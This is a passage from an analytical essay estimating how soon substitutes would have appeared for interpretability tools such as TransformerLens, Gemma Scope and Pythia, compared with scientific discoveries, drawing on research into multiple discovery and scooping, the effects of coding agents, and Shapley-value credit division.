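| March 2024 | Paper on pyvene, an open library from Stanford University |
| July 2024 | Paper on NNsight and its remote service, NDIF |
| April 2026 | TransformerLens 3.0 |

Garcon was a short program of around 1,000 lines, according to Elhage and colleagues, although it relied heavily on systems that Anthropic already had. They published a detailed account of the design and invited other AI laboratories to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar. Nanda, a co-author, had already seen the design work when he wrote TransformerLens, but anyone else could have read the published account.

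At least one other person had a similar idea at about the same time. PyPI's *Unseal* describes an open library for interpretability that uses hooks, pieces of code that run whenever a model reaches a chosen point. The page is undated, but the files were uploaded with a version of the upload program that came out in February 2022. The larger of the two files is only 23 kilobytes. The following year, a programmer new to the field took part in an interpretability hackathon, was struck by how bad the tools were, and announced *nice-hooks* (2023) a few weeks later.

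Neither library became a standard, and perhaps neither was an adequate substitute. By mid-2024, adequate substitutes clearly existed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NNsight against pyvene and other libraries on the same tasks and found similar speeds, so they advised choosing by ease of use, features and fit with existing work. The observed gap between TransformerLens and an adequate substitute was therefore about a year and a half. The true delay was probably shorter, since the code took little work to write and the design was public. A range of a few months to 18 months seems reasonable.

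Outsiders could easily replace Garcon's thousand lines of code, but not the machines it ran on. Anthropic had built Garcon for models too large to run on one computer. TransformerLens made the interface available within a year, mostly for small models, but NDIF's shared machines for large models came two and a half years after the Garcon article.

Upkeep also takes more work and money than the first version suggests. The 2025 appeal on Manifund was for $10,000 to pay Bryce Meyer, then the library's maintainer, for two months, or $60,000 a year. Much of the work went on new models. Until version 3.0, the maintainers had to rewrite each new model design inside the library, and Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support fell behind what people wanted to study. The new version wraps the original model code instead. It took more than a year to develop and raised the number of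 supported designs from roughly two dozen to 48. Meyer had to step back before it was finished, and Larson took over in February 2026. Someone working alone for a few weeks could have matched the early TransformerLens, but not four years of upkeep.

### Released SAEs

| Date | Release | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Gemma Scope | Every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B |
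| October 2024 | Llama Scope | Every layer of Llama 3.1 8B |
| September 2025 (date of paper) | Gemma Scope 2 | Every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| February 2026 | DLM-Scope | Six layers, typically, of each of several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |

*Llama Scope* (2024), a similar set of SAEs, came out about two months after Gemma Scope. Its developers knew of Gemma Scope by the time they published, because their paper compares the two. They had probably begun before Gemma Scope came out, though, because two months is very little time to plan, train and write up a full set of SAEs. The comparison also lists SAEs that Anthropic had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, and SAEs that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4, with up to 16 million. So at least four teams could do this kind of work in 2024. But outsiders could make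 little use of the SAEs for Claude and GPT-4, because they had no access to the models themselves.

Whether Llama Scope was an adequate substitute depended on the user. Someone who wanted good coverage of any modern open model would have lost about two months without Gemma Scope. Someone who needed a range of SAE sizes would have lost more, because Llama Scope came in two sizes and Gemma Scope in up to seven. Researchers studying Gemma 2 itself would have had to train their own SAEs.

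Training a few SAEs is cheap. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports training an SAE on a model with a billion parameters in 7.91 hours on one GPU, the kind of chip most AI developers use. At $3 an hour, that is about $24. For *DLM-Scope* (2026), researchers typically trained 36 SAEs per model, each on 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), using one to six GPUs. EleutherAI trained its SAEs for two of the smallest Pythia models on far more text, 8.2 billion tokens according to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), but models that small cost little to run.

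Gemma Scope was a much larger job. Counting every level of sparsity, it contains more than 2,000 SAEs, each trained on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens. Training them took about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, which researchers usually put at about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope needed about $6 \times 10^{22}$. A recent GPU that sustains 200 to 400 trillion operations a second would need 43,000 to 86,000 hours, which would cost $130,000 to $260,000 at the same $3 an hour. This rough figure leaves out failed runs, salaries and storage. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes), and had to build a system of shared servers to read them fast enough.

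Even so, at least one university could meet the cost, since Llama Scope came from Fudan University. Without Gemma Scope, users would probably have waited between two months and a year for a substitute, allowing for those whom Llama Scope would not have satisfied.

Gemma Scope 2 may have been harder for an outsider to replace. McDougall and colleagues adapted the training code and tutorial from the first release, whereas an outsider would have had to write their own. The work was also more difficult because some of the new components read several layers at once, and the number of parameters in such a component grows with the square of the number of layers it covers.

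### Model suites

| Date | Release | Models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Pythia | 16 models, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters |
| December 2023 | Amber, from the LLM360 project | One model with 7 billion parameters |
| February 2024 | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters |
| November 2024 to spring 2025 | OLMo 2 | Four sizes from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters |

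All of these came with their training data and copies saved at many stages of training. Without Pythia, a researcher who only wanted to watch one fairly large model learn would have waited eight to ten months, and one who wanted to compare models of several sizes would have waited about two years for OLMo 2. That comparison would also have been less controlled, because OLMo 2's developers trained the larger models on more text, while every Pythia model saw the same amount. The Pythia paper's finding about 65,000 training steps depends on comparing models of several sizes, so the two-year delay is the relevant one.

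The observed gaps may also understate the delay, because OLMo's developers cited Pythia as one of the most open earlier releases. Without that example, they might have published less or published it later.

Computing power does not explain why substitutes took longer to appear for Pythia than for Gemma Scope. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Pythia's 16 models have about 50 billion parameters in total and each saw about 300 billion tokens, so training them took about $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, not much more than Gemma Scope. Many companies were using far more than that to train their own models in 2023. But a useful suite takes planning, because a developer who didn't save the early stages of training has to train the model again to get them, whereas anyone can train an SAE on a finished model. The developer also has to publish the training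 data, which most companies are unwilling to do.

### Why the three kinds differ

| Kind of tool | What a newcomer would find hardest | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Library (TransformerLens) | Years of upkeep | A few months to 18 months |
| Released SAEs (Gemma Scope) | Computing power and specialised engineering | Two months to a year |
| Model suite (Pythia) | Computing power, early planning and willingness to publish data | Eight months to more than two years |

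Cost alone is therefore a poor guide to how long it would have taken someone else to build a similar tool. Gemma Scope cost far more than the first version of TransformerLens, but its first serious rival came sooner, because SAEs were fashionable in 2024 and several well-funded teams were already training them. A library needs almost no computing power, but somebody has to be willing to answer questions and fix other people's bugs for years.

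The ranges are wide, and each rests on one example. Someone estimating the delay for a different library should repeat the four steps rather than reuse the figure for TransformerLens.

### Tools that users build for themselves

Garcon, TransformerLens and nice-hooks all came from people who wanted to use them. This is common in science. In 1976 Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, published an analysis of 111 innovations in four kinds of scientific instrument, including the electron microscope. Users had invented, built and first tested about 80% of the innovations that made the instruments significantly more useful, and manufacturers usually became involved later.

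If users invent most tools, a tool that many people need has many potential inventors, which suggests that someone else would have built it soon. But users mainly build for themselves, and a field may have ten private versions of a tool before anyone releases one. Von Hippel's figures, like Krauss's, are also based on successes, so they leave out good instruments that never left the laboratory that built them.

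The private versions can be very hard to replace. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied scientists who had lost equipment or materials in about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents in Europe and North America. They compared 244 affected heads of laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere, for up to 20 years before and after the accidents. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers after the accident, or 18% fewer when weighted by the standing of the journal. Their output showed no sign of recovering, even after 15 to 20 years.

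Most of the lasting harm came from equipment and materials that the scientists had made themselves:

| What the laboratory lost | Estimated effect | Change in weighted publications |
|---|---|---|
| At least some self-built equipment or materials | −0.28 | −24% |
| Only things that suppliers sell | −0.06 (not significant) | −6% |

Scientists who lost only things they could buy again had lower output for two years and then recovered. Output did not change significantly for colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage, or for scientists who lost less than $100,000. Distress probably does not explain the drop, since papers with the laboratory head as first author did not decline. Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge that laboratories that built their own equipment may have differed in other ways, so the contrast between the two rows is less certain than the overall loss.

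A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, shows why money is a poor measure here. The university estimated the damage at $4 million, but one scientist's worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

By this standard, a set of SAEs is closer to the equipment that suppliers sell. It is expensive mostly because of the computing time, which anyone with the money can buy. The accumulated fixes, documentation and habits around an old library are more like the genetic strains. The comparison is limited because the study measures what the owners lost, not what science lost, and other laboratories may have made some of the missing discoveries. Also, once a toolmaker releases software, copies exist in hundreds of places, so no fire can destroy them all.

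### Why the first tool can last, even if it is easy to copy

TransformerLens still had a large following in 2026, years after adequate substitutes appeared. One reason is that many people enter the field through the ARENA course, which uses TransformerLens for its exercises. The library's project page also directs beginners to ARENA. Someone who has learned one library has little reason to learn another that runs at the same speed.

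Shared names matter too. Researchers refer to places inside a model by the labels TransformerLens gives them, and years of published notebooks use those labels. When Larson changed the labels in version 3.0, he kept a layer of software that translates the old ones so that existing code would still run. He expects to keep it throughout the 3.x versions despite the work of maintaining it. If the library's own maintainer can't simply drop the old labels, a rival would struggle even more to replace them.

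Other tools also come to depend on the first one or divide the work with it. The maintainers of TransformerLens removed its SAE functions in version 2.0, and Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* directed users to SAELens instead. A rival would then have had to work with SAELens as well.

As with FlowJo, this loyalty is weak evidence of counterfactual value. If Unseal had become dominant instead, the courses and notebooks would have used its labels.

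A popular tool's advantages also make the absence of rivals hard to interpret. Gemma Scope, a complete set of SAEs for Gemma 2, is free, so nobody has much reason to train another. Its release may have deterred others from making a substitute, so the lack of one doesn't show that only Google DeepMind could have made such a set. Similarly, people who might have written a rival to a software library often contribute to the existing one, and an evaluator sees a single thriving project where there might otherwise have been several.

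Evaluators can look at users whom the tool didn't serve. For years TransformerLens could load only model designs that someone had rewritten for it, and its support for Mamba, a design that works quite differently from most language models, was still preliminary in version 3.0. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a study of how Mamba recalls facts had already used NNsight by July 2024. Other people supplied something where TransformerLens left a need unmet, which suggests that they would also have done so for the needs it met. Evaluators can also look for projects that stopped soon after the tool came out, and ask their developers why.

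### How far coding agents have cut the cost of rebuilding

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, have made the first version of a library much cheaper to build. Neuronpedia's team wrote in April 2026 that making an interpretability tool or starting a research project is often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt" (Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The same post introduces several new tools from the community, including InterpKit, which aims to let people use a single command to run common interpretability experiments on any model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

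That is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and InterpKit was still an early test version. But Neuronpedia replaced its own software in August 2026 with help from AI coding tools, which supports the same view. Larson is also building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft the code connecting TransformerLens to a new model design. If it works well, it will reduce upkeep, which has been the most expensive part of running the library.

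Making a library easier to rebuild lowers its value in two ways: it shortens the delay before a substitute exists, and it reduces how much time each user saves. Take the hypothetical library again, which saves three weeks on each of 100 projects a year. With a delay of 18 months, it saves 450 researcher-weeks. Suppose those 18 months consist of nine before anyone starts on a substitute, six to write it, and three before users trust it. If agents cut the writing to two weeks, the delay falls to 12.5 months and the value to about 313 researcher-weeks.

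But users have agents too. If writing their own code now takes a week and a half instead of four weeks, and using the library still takes one week, each project saves only half a week. The library's value then drops to about 52 researcher-weeks. It may still be worth writing, since its author also has an agent and might need only two weeks. These figures apply to a library released now and don't measure what TransformerLens was worth in 2022.

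Agents have done less to make expensive releases easier to replace. They can write the training code for a set of SAEs and perhaps make it more efficient, but someone still has to pay for tens of thousands of GPU hours. The same is true of a model suite, and an agent can't persuade a company to publish its training data.

Trust also takes time to build. An error in a library that exposes activations can produce a convincing but false result, so TransformerLens 3.0 includes tests that compare its outputs with those of the original models. An agent could write similar tests for a new library in a day, but users would still not know which mistakes the tests had missed. With an older library, many people have already run into those mistakes. When tools are easy to build, there are also more of them to search through to find the good ones. Lin and colleagues launched a public directory of interpretability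 tools and papers because much of the new work was hard to discover.

Coding agents may even make popular tools more dominant. A published instruction file that teaches agents to use TransformerLens describes it as the "de facto standard library" for this kind of research on models like GPT-2. A researcher who asks an agent for an experiment without naming a library may well get code that uses TransformerLens. Although writing a rival takes much less work than it did in 2022, getting people to use it may have become harder.

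## Estimating how soon someone else would have made the discovery, and comparing the two

The delay for a discovery is harder to estimate than the delay for a tool. People keep building rival libraries after the first one appears, and an evaluator can date them. But once someone has published a finding, others gain little by making it again, so rivals who were close to it usually turn to something else. The best evidence comes from multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same finding or invention.

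### The case that someone else would have found it

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. *Are Inventions Inevitable*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), lists 148 such cases and concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is.

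In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. This is good evidence because the later discoverers could not have copied results they had never seen.

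Merton also pointed to how much scientists worry about being first, which they would have little reason to do if nobody else were close. As the historian Brooke describes the argument, discoveries that seem to have had one discoverer would have had several if the first announcement had not cut the others' work short. That is probably true of many discoveries, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because a discovery made only once can then be counted as support, just like one made twice.

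Merton (1963) later added, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, that a discovery is inevitable only if enough competent people work on the problem. Nobody knows how many are enough, because historians rarely count those who tried and failed. If funders concluded that duplicate work was wasteful and paid for only one team per problem, many discoveries might stop being inevitable.

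He used the same idea to explain scientific genius. He argued that other people would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. Suppose a scientist makes 20 findings, each two years before anyone else would have. Together they put science ahead by 40 finding-years, even though each one was replaceable. The same reasoning applies to someone who writes ten useful software libraries, each a year before anyone else would have.

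### Why the lists can't give a rate

Lists of multiples show that several people can make the same discovery, but not how often they do. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery*, points out that nobody compiled the discoveries made only once. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples, which would be about half of all important advances if there were 300, but 1% if there were 15,000.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same discovery. Lists of multiples credit continental drift to several people, from Abraham Ortelius in 1596 to Alfred Wegener in 1912. But Ortelius had only noticed that the continents looked as if they had once been joined, and a geologist in 1912 could not have used that remark in place of Wegener's evidence from rocks and fossils. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention*, Brian Potter counts an invention as a multiple if other people made serious attempts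 at it that failed. That is a sensible way to find out how many people wanted an invention, but to estimate a delay, we would also need to know how far the others were from succeeding.

*The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Lemley, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. The exceptions often came from an accident or an experimental error. These surveys start from technologies that turned out to matter, so they provide little evidence about ordinary ones.

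Lists of multiples also don't show whether tools or discoveries are easier to replace. They include telescopes and thermometers alongside calculus and natural selection. They also include the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, which two people invented independently in the 1740s. To compare the two kinds of work, someone would have to count all the tools and all the discoveries of a period, including the ones that only one person made.

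Studies that begin with all the work in a field find much lower rates. Clancy describes a 1966 survey in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Of those who answered, 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. The rate is lower still for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02% of the successful applications from roughly that period.

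### Scientists who were beaten to publication

Hill and Stein (2025), the two economists who later studied AlphaFold2, made the most careful measurement in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They looked for pairs of teams that solved the same protein structure without knowing about each other. Structural biologists must deposit a structure in a public archive before a journal will publish it, and the archive keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before either can see the other's, both must have solved it independently, and the team whose structure comes out second has been "scooped".

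Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. They involved 3,279 of the archive's 67,297 projects, or about 5%. The scooped papers appeared in less prestigious journals and received 21% fewer citations than the winners. This is a smaller penalty than scientists fear, as Hill and Stein learned by surveying 822 structural biologists:

| | What scientists expected | What the archive shows |
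|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing a scooped project | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by being second | 59% | 21% |

So Merton was right that scientists worry about rivals, but their worry is poor evidence of how many rivals they have.

If the winner of one of these races had not published, the losing team would have published the same structure within months, because it had already finished. The winner gets 56% of the two papers' citations, but the winner's counterfactual value is only what other people did with the structure in those few months.

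The 5% includes only cases where the second team finished within a few months of the first, so it leaves out teams that were further behind. If the typical window is four months on either side, the figure implies roughly a 7% chance per year that an independent team would complete the same structure. This estimate is rough, and the archive also contains many repeat structures that were never discoveries.

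Hill and Stein separately studied teams that had started their experiments but not deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped at the last stage, and they tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. Being first therefore changes what rivals produce, and an estimate of a discovery's value should include that effect. The effect is similar to the earlier case of a library whose release saves another team from writing its own.

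Races are much more common for work that looks important beforehand. Clancy, citing an earlier draft of the study, reports that proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. In related data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

An extra competitor may bring a discovery forward slightly but also make it worse. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who then rush. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), teams working on the most competitive proteins deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority ones, and the quality was significantly lower.

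These results may not carry over well to interpretability. A protein structure has one right answer, and biologists largely agree on when they have found it. Two teams studying how a language model does arithmetic could both be right and still describe different parts of the process, so neither paper would fully replace the other.

### From a yearly chance to a delay

A rate of multiple discovery gives a rough idea of how long a field would wait for a replacement. Suppose there is a fixed chance $p$ each year that someone else makes the discovery. The average wait is $1/p$ years. But a finding about a particular language model may only be useful for a few years, and any head start beyond that adds nothing. If the finding stays useful for $T$ years, the average head start that counts is

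$$D = \frac{1 - (1-p)^T}{p}$$

| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average wait | Head start that counts if the finding is useful for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 40 years | 4.8 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | almost 0% | 2 years | 1.9 years |

Clancy concludes from a similar calculation that for most papers, the chance that anyone else would do the same work within 20 years is below 50%. For important ideas the yearly chance might be 10%, so somebody probably would do the work in that time. The table also shows that the difference between a yearly chance of 2.5% and one of 10% hardly matters for a finding with a short useful life; whether a rival was already close matters much more.

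The yearly chance of a discovery is probably not fixed. A discovery may become easier as the knowledge around it grows, or less likely as the field loses interest. This is hard to test because scientists normally hear about each other's results, though wars and closed borders have sometimes kept them from doing so.

During the First World War, scientists on each side had little access to the other side's journals, and citations between the two sides fell by 85% compared with other citations. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria and colleagues, who compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics moved further apart each year. If discoveries were inevitable, the two communities should have kept working on much the same things.

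Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. This supports the view that a discovery can go decades without anyone else making it. However, paper titles show only what scientists worked on, and the most important ideas may have crossed the border or been discovered twice.

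### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

For a few discoveries, nobody else seems to have been close. Évariste Galois died in 1832, leaving work on equations that later grew into group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. It remained unpublished until 1846, and nobody produced anything comparable in those 14 years. This is unusually direct evidence, because other mathematicians could neither build on his work nor drop the problem on learning that he had solved it.

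Albert Einstein later wrote that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, and other physicists already had much of the mathematics. General relativity, by contrast, needed more obscure mathematics, and the people who came closest to it were arguably following Einstein's own work. If so, they would have been much further behind without him.

A discovery can be decades ahead of its time and still have little counterfactual value. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and several scientists rediscovered them in 1900. His lead was 34 years, but hardly anyone used the laws during that time, so genetics might have developed much the same without him. In the formula $V = w \times D$, the delay was long but the yearly value was close to zero. Similarly, Barbara McClintock found in the 1940s that some genes move around within chromosomes, but most geneticists accepted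 this only after molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s.

Tools can be hard to replace too. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek discovered microorganisms with microscopes he had made himself, and he kept his method of making lenses secret. Many years passed before equally powerful microscopes became generally available. Here the tool and the discovery were equally hard to replace, because nobody could make the discovery without the tool.

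A scientist found green fluorescent protein while studying how jellyfish glow, a question few other people were working on. Biologists now attach the protein to other proteins to see them inside cells, a technique several laboratories tried at about the same time. The protein might otherwise have gone undiscovered for decades, but once it was known, the tool would have arrived almost as soon without any one of those laboratories.

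People looking for exceptions collected these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common exceptions are. But they fit Clancy's view that the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody can foresee.

### Two teams and the same result about SAEs

Interpretability has a clear recent case of near-simultaneous discovery. In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied how features share dimensions in very small networks. The paper suggested that one way to separate them was to look for a larger set of sparse features. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could recover known features from artificial data, and gave early results for a small language model.

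Two teams then showed that SAEs find interpretable features in language models. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, released their paper on September 15, 2023, using small models from the Pythia suite. Anthropic's team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much more detailed study of a one-layer model, on October 4.

The gap between the two teams was 19 days. If the finding was worth 100 researcher-weeks a year to other groups, as in the earlier example, having it 19 days earlier was worth about five researcher-weeks. If either team had dropped out, the field would still have had the basic claim at almost the same time.

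The actual delay depends on which result led researchers to take up SAEs. Some may have done so only because Anthropic's paper examined so many features so closely, and a comparable demonstration might have taken the other team several more months. Others may have cared more that the method worked on ordinary models with several layers, which Cunningham and colleagues showed.

Both teams could draw on the work from 2022, so their near tie shows that the result was within reach by 2023, but it is little help in estimating how long the field would have waited without that earlier work. The wait probably wouldn't have been decades, because methods for finding sparse features date from the 1990s, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues had applied one to a language model in 2021. A delay of several months to two years seems plausible for the 2022 step, though there is no good way to check this.

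In this case, the discovery was at least as replaceable as the tools that followed. The field would have waited between two months and a year for a substitute for Gemma Scope, but only weeks for another paper showing that SAEs work.

### Whether tools are easier to replace

One argument is that people notice when a tool is missing, building it is predictable engineering, and many people have the skills, so someone will build it before long.

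A visible need makes both tools and discoveries easier to replace, so it doesn't give us much reason to separate them. People notice missing libraries, and TransformerLens and nice-hooks both began because their makers were frustrated with existing tools. Scientists also notice when an important protein has no known structure, and many of them work on the most important ones. Some useful tools, though, such as green fluorescent protein, met a need that almost nobody was trying to meet when the original material was found.

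The claim about predictable engineering is more convincing. Merton accepted that almost any scientist who works seriously on a routine problem will solve it, while a hard one may need many attempts. Suppose a competent team has a 90% chance of finishing a library it starts, but only a 20% chance of solving a scientific problem. About ten independent teams would have to work on the problem to make a solution as likely as the library is with one team. This supports the view that tools are more replaceable, at least for software libraries and for applying a known method to a new model. The argument doesn't apply to AlphaFold2, since many capable groups had tried to predict protein shapes for years without coming close to its accuracy.

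Whether many people can do the work varies too much between libraries, sets of SAEs and model suites to support a general rule.

### Whether tools are harder to replace

The opposite argument is that toolmakers get little career reward, face high fixed costs and must maintain their tools for years, while scientists compete to make discoveries first. A tool may therefore remain unbuilt even though everyone wants it.

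The evidence on rewards is mixed. Many researchers use software without citing it, and TransformerLens's maintainer had to appeal for donations. But Krauss's studies found that papers introducing methods are common among the most cited. A successful first release can therefore do a lot for someone's career, though fixing other people's problems four years later probably does much less.

Coming second may also be worse for a toolmaker than for a discoverer. Scooped papers in structural biology still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. A second software library that does the same job as an established one may attract very few users, because people have already learned the first. This could discourage people from building a tool if they know that a competitor is ahead. But it shouldn't discourage anyone when no competitor exists, which is the relevant case for the counterfactual.

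High fixed costs exclude some possible builders of a tool, but some discoveries have high fixed costs too. Finding the Higgs boson required a particle accelerator that cost billions. As Llama Scope showed, high costs don't reliably cause a long delay. The length of the delay depends on whether anyone who can afford the work also wants to do it.

Upkeep is a better reason to expect a difference, because a library, unlike a published finding, can stop working when a new kind of model comes out. Someone else could have released a first version of the library within a few months, but a dependable, maintained version would have taken much longer. An evaluator should decide which version users needed.

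About 5% of structural biology projects were in a late-stage race. Races were concentrated among prominent discoveries, so the argument that someone else would soon have made the discovery holds for those but not for ordinary ones. Interpretability may have fewer races than structural biology because it has fewer people for each open problem, though the SAE papers show that it has some.

Prominent discoveries may therefore be easier to replace than well-maintained libraries, and obscure discoveries harder to replace than either. But obscure discoveries usually have a small yearly value, so combining the long delay of an average paper with the large yearly value of a famous one would be a mistake.

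The earlier invented examples show how much the delay can change a comparison. The library saves 300 researcher-weeks a year and has a delay of 18 months, so it is worth 450 before costs. The finding saves 100 a year. Assume that people use it for five years:

| How close the rivals were | Head start | Value of the finding in researcher-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A rival would have published in six months | 0.5 years | 50 |
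| Each year, someone else had a 50% chance of making the finding | 1.9 years | 194 |
| Each year, someone else had a 10% chance | 4.1 years | 410 |

In the last row, the finding is worth almost as much as a library that is three times more useful each year. If the evaluator can't tell which row applies, the comparison should cover all of them.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

German universities suffered two disasters that seem to offer a direct comparison of people with equipment. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed university facilities. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, estimated how each loss affected the output of science departments in Germany and Austria:

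| Loss | Immediate fall in output | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of human capital (the scientists) | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| 10% of physical capital (the facilities) | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

(A standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies.) Losing scientists did four times as much immediate damage as losing buildings, and departments did not recover from it. This is good evidence that a university should worry more about losing its researchers than its buildings, but it doesn't show that discoverers are harder to replace than tools.

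A department that lost a physicist may have lost someone who could build instruments as well as make discoveries, and this could explain part of the lasting damage. Many of the dismissed scientists also kept working abroad, so their old departments lost more than science as a whole did, and a discovery's counterfactual value depends on what the whole field would have lost without it.

Bombed buildings are also a poor stand-in for research tools, because much of what a university loses in an air raid is standard equipment that it can buy again. Baruffaldi and Gaessler, who found lasting harm when scientists lost equipment they had built themselves, think this helps explain why their results differ from Waldinger's. They also followed individual scientists, whereas Waldinger studied departments, which can recover by hiring new people.

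Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study shows that replacing old tools can help. Among scientists who lost self-built equipment, only those in older laboratories recovered, and they also changed their research direction the most. Scientists in very old laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that outdated equipment had kept scientists working on old topics, though those in older laboratories may also have had more money or better connections.

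Substitutes matter here, as they do for software. *Fire & mice* (Baruffaldi, 2020) studied an interruption in the supply of research mice and found the strongest effects among scientists who had no alternative. The affected scientists also did more work on topics that were new to them. To estimate what a lost tool was worth, an evaluator would have to subtract the value of that new work from the loss.

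### Discoveries made by AI systems

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some that experts had been trying to solve for decades. Older rates of multiple discovery are therefore a poor guide to how soon someone else would make a similar discovery now. A mathematical problem that human experts had a 2.5% chance of solving each year might have a 50% chance of being solved each year once several groups can run capable models on it. Counting only the first five years, the average head start from solving it first would fall from 4.8 years to 1.9.

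The effect should be greatest where people can state the problem precisely and check the answer easily, as with formal proofs, which a computer can check. It should be smaller where the work depends on slow experiments or where nobody has thought to ask the question. AI may eventually help with neglected questions too, because agents can try many ideas that no researcher would spend a year on, though someone still has to recognize which results matter.

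Access to the best models also affects the delay. If a company makes a discovery with a model it hasn't released, outsiders may have to wait until they have one that is about as capable. If that takes four months, and it takes another two for someone to try the same problem, the delay is six months, however long the problem had been open. If other companies already have equally strong private models, the delay could be only weeks.

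Multiple discoveries will also be weaker evidence that a result is true than they were in Merton's time. Merton argued that when several people reach the same result independently, this helps to confirm it. Two groups that give the same question to the same model are not independent in that way, and they may repeat the same mistake. Formal proofs avoid this problem because they can be checked regardless of who found them, but it remains for matching explanations of a language model's behaviour.

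AI can reduce a discovery's yearly value as well as the delay before someone else would have made it. If an agent lets each of the 25 groups in the invented example test the wrong explanation in half a week, the finding saves at most 12.5 researcher-weeks a year instead of 100. With a six-month delay, its value drops from 50 researcher-weeks to about six. Coding agents cut the library's value from 450 to about 52 in the earlier example, so AI reduces the value of the finding and the library by nearly the same proportion in these two cases.

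Shared tools could become more valuable relative to individual discoveries if agents use them heavily. An agent testing an explanation still needs access to the model's activations, and a hundred agents may run far more experiments than the researchers who used the library before. Even if the library saves only a few minutes per experiment, the total could be large, though the time saved matters only if the experiments are worth running.

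## Dividing credit between toolmakers and the people who use their tools

Suppose a study is worth 12 units to a field and needs both a software library and a researcher who can use that library. A contributor's but-for value is what the field would lose if only that contributor were missing. Removing either the library or the researcher would prevent the study, so each has a but-for value of 12. These values add up to 24, twice what the study is worth.

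Both claims are true. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for them could each have changed the result, so each of the three is responsible for the victory.

Adding such claims together counts the same value more than once. A funder that paid for both the library and the study might receive two honest reports of 12 units each and conclude that its grants had produced 24. But if it had made neither grant, the field would have lost only 12. The double counting gets worse as studies use more tools. If a study worth 12 units needs a model suite, a library, a set of SAEs and a researcher, the four but-for values add up to 48.

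### Shapley values, with and without a rival tool

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley set out in 1953, divides a joint result so that the shares add up to the whole. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A library and a researcher can join in two orders. In both, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 12, so each gets the average, 6.

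Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the general formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

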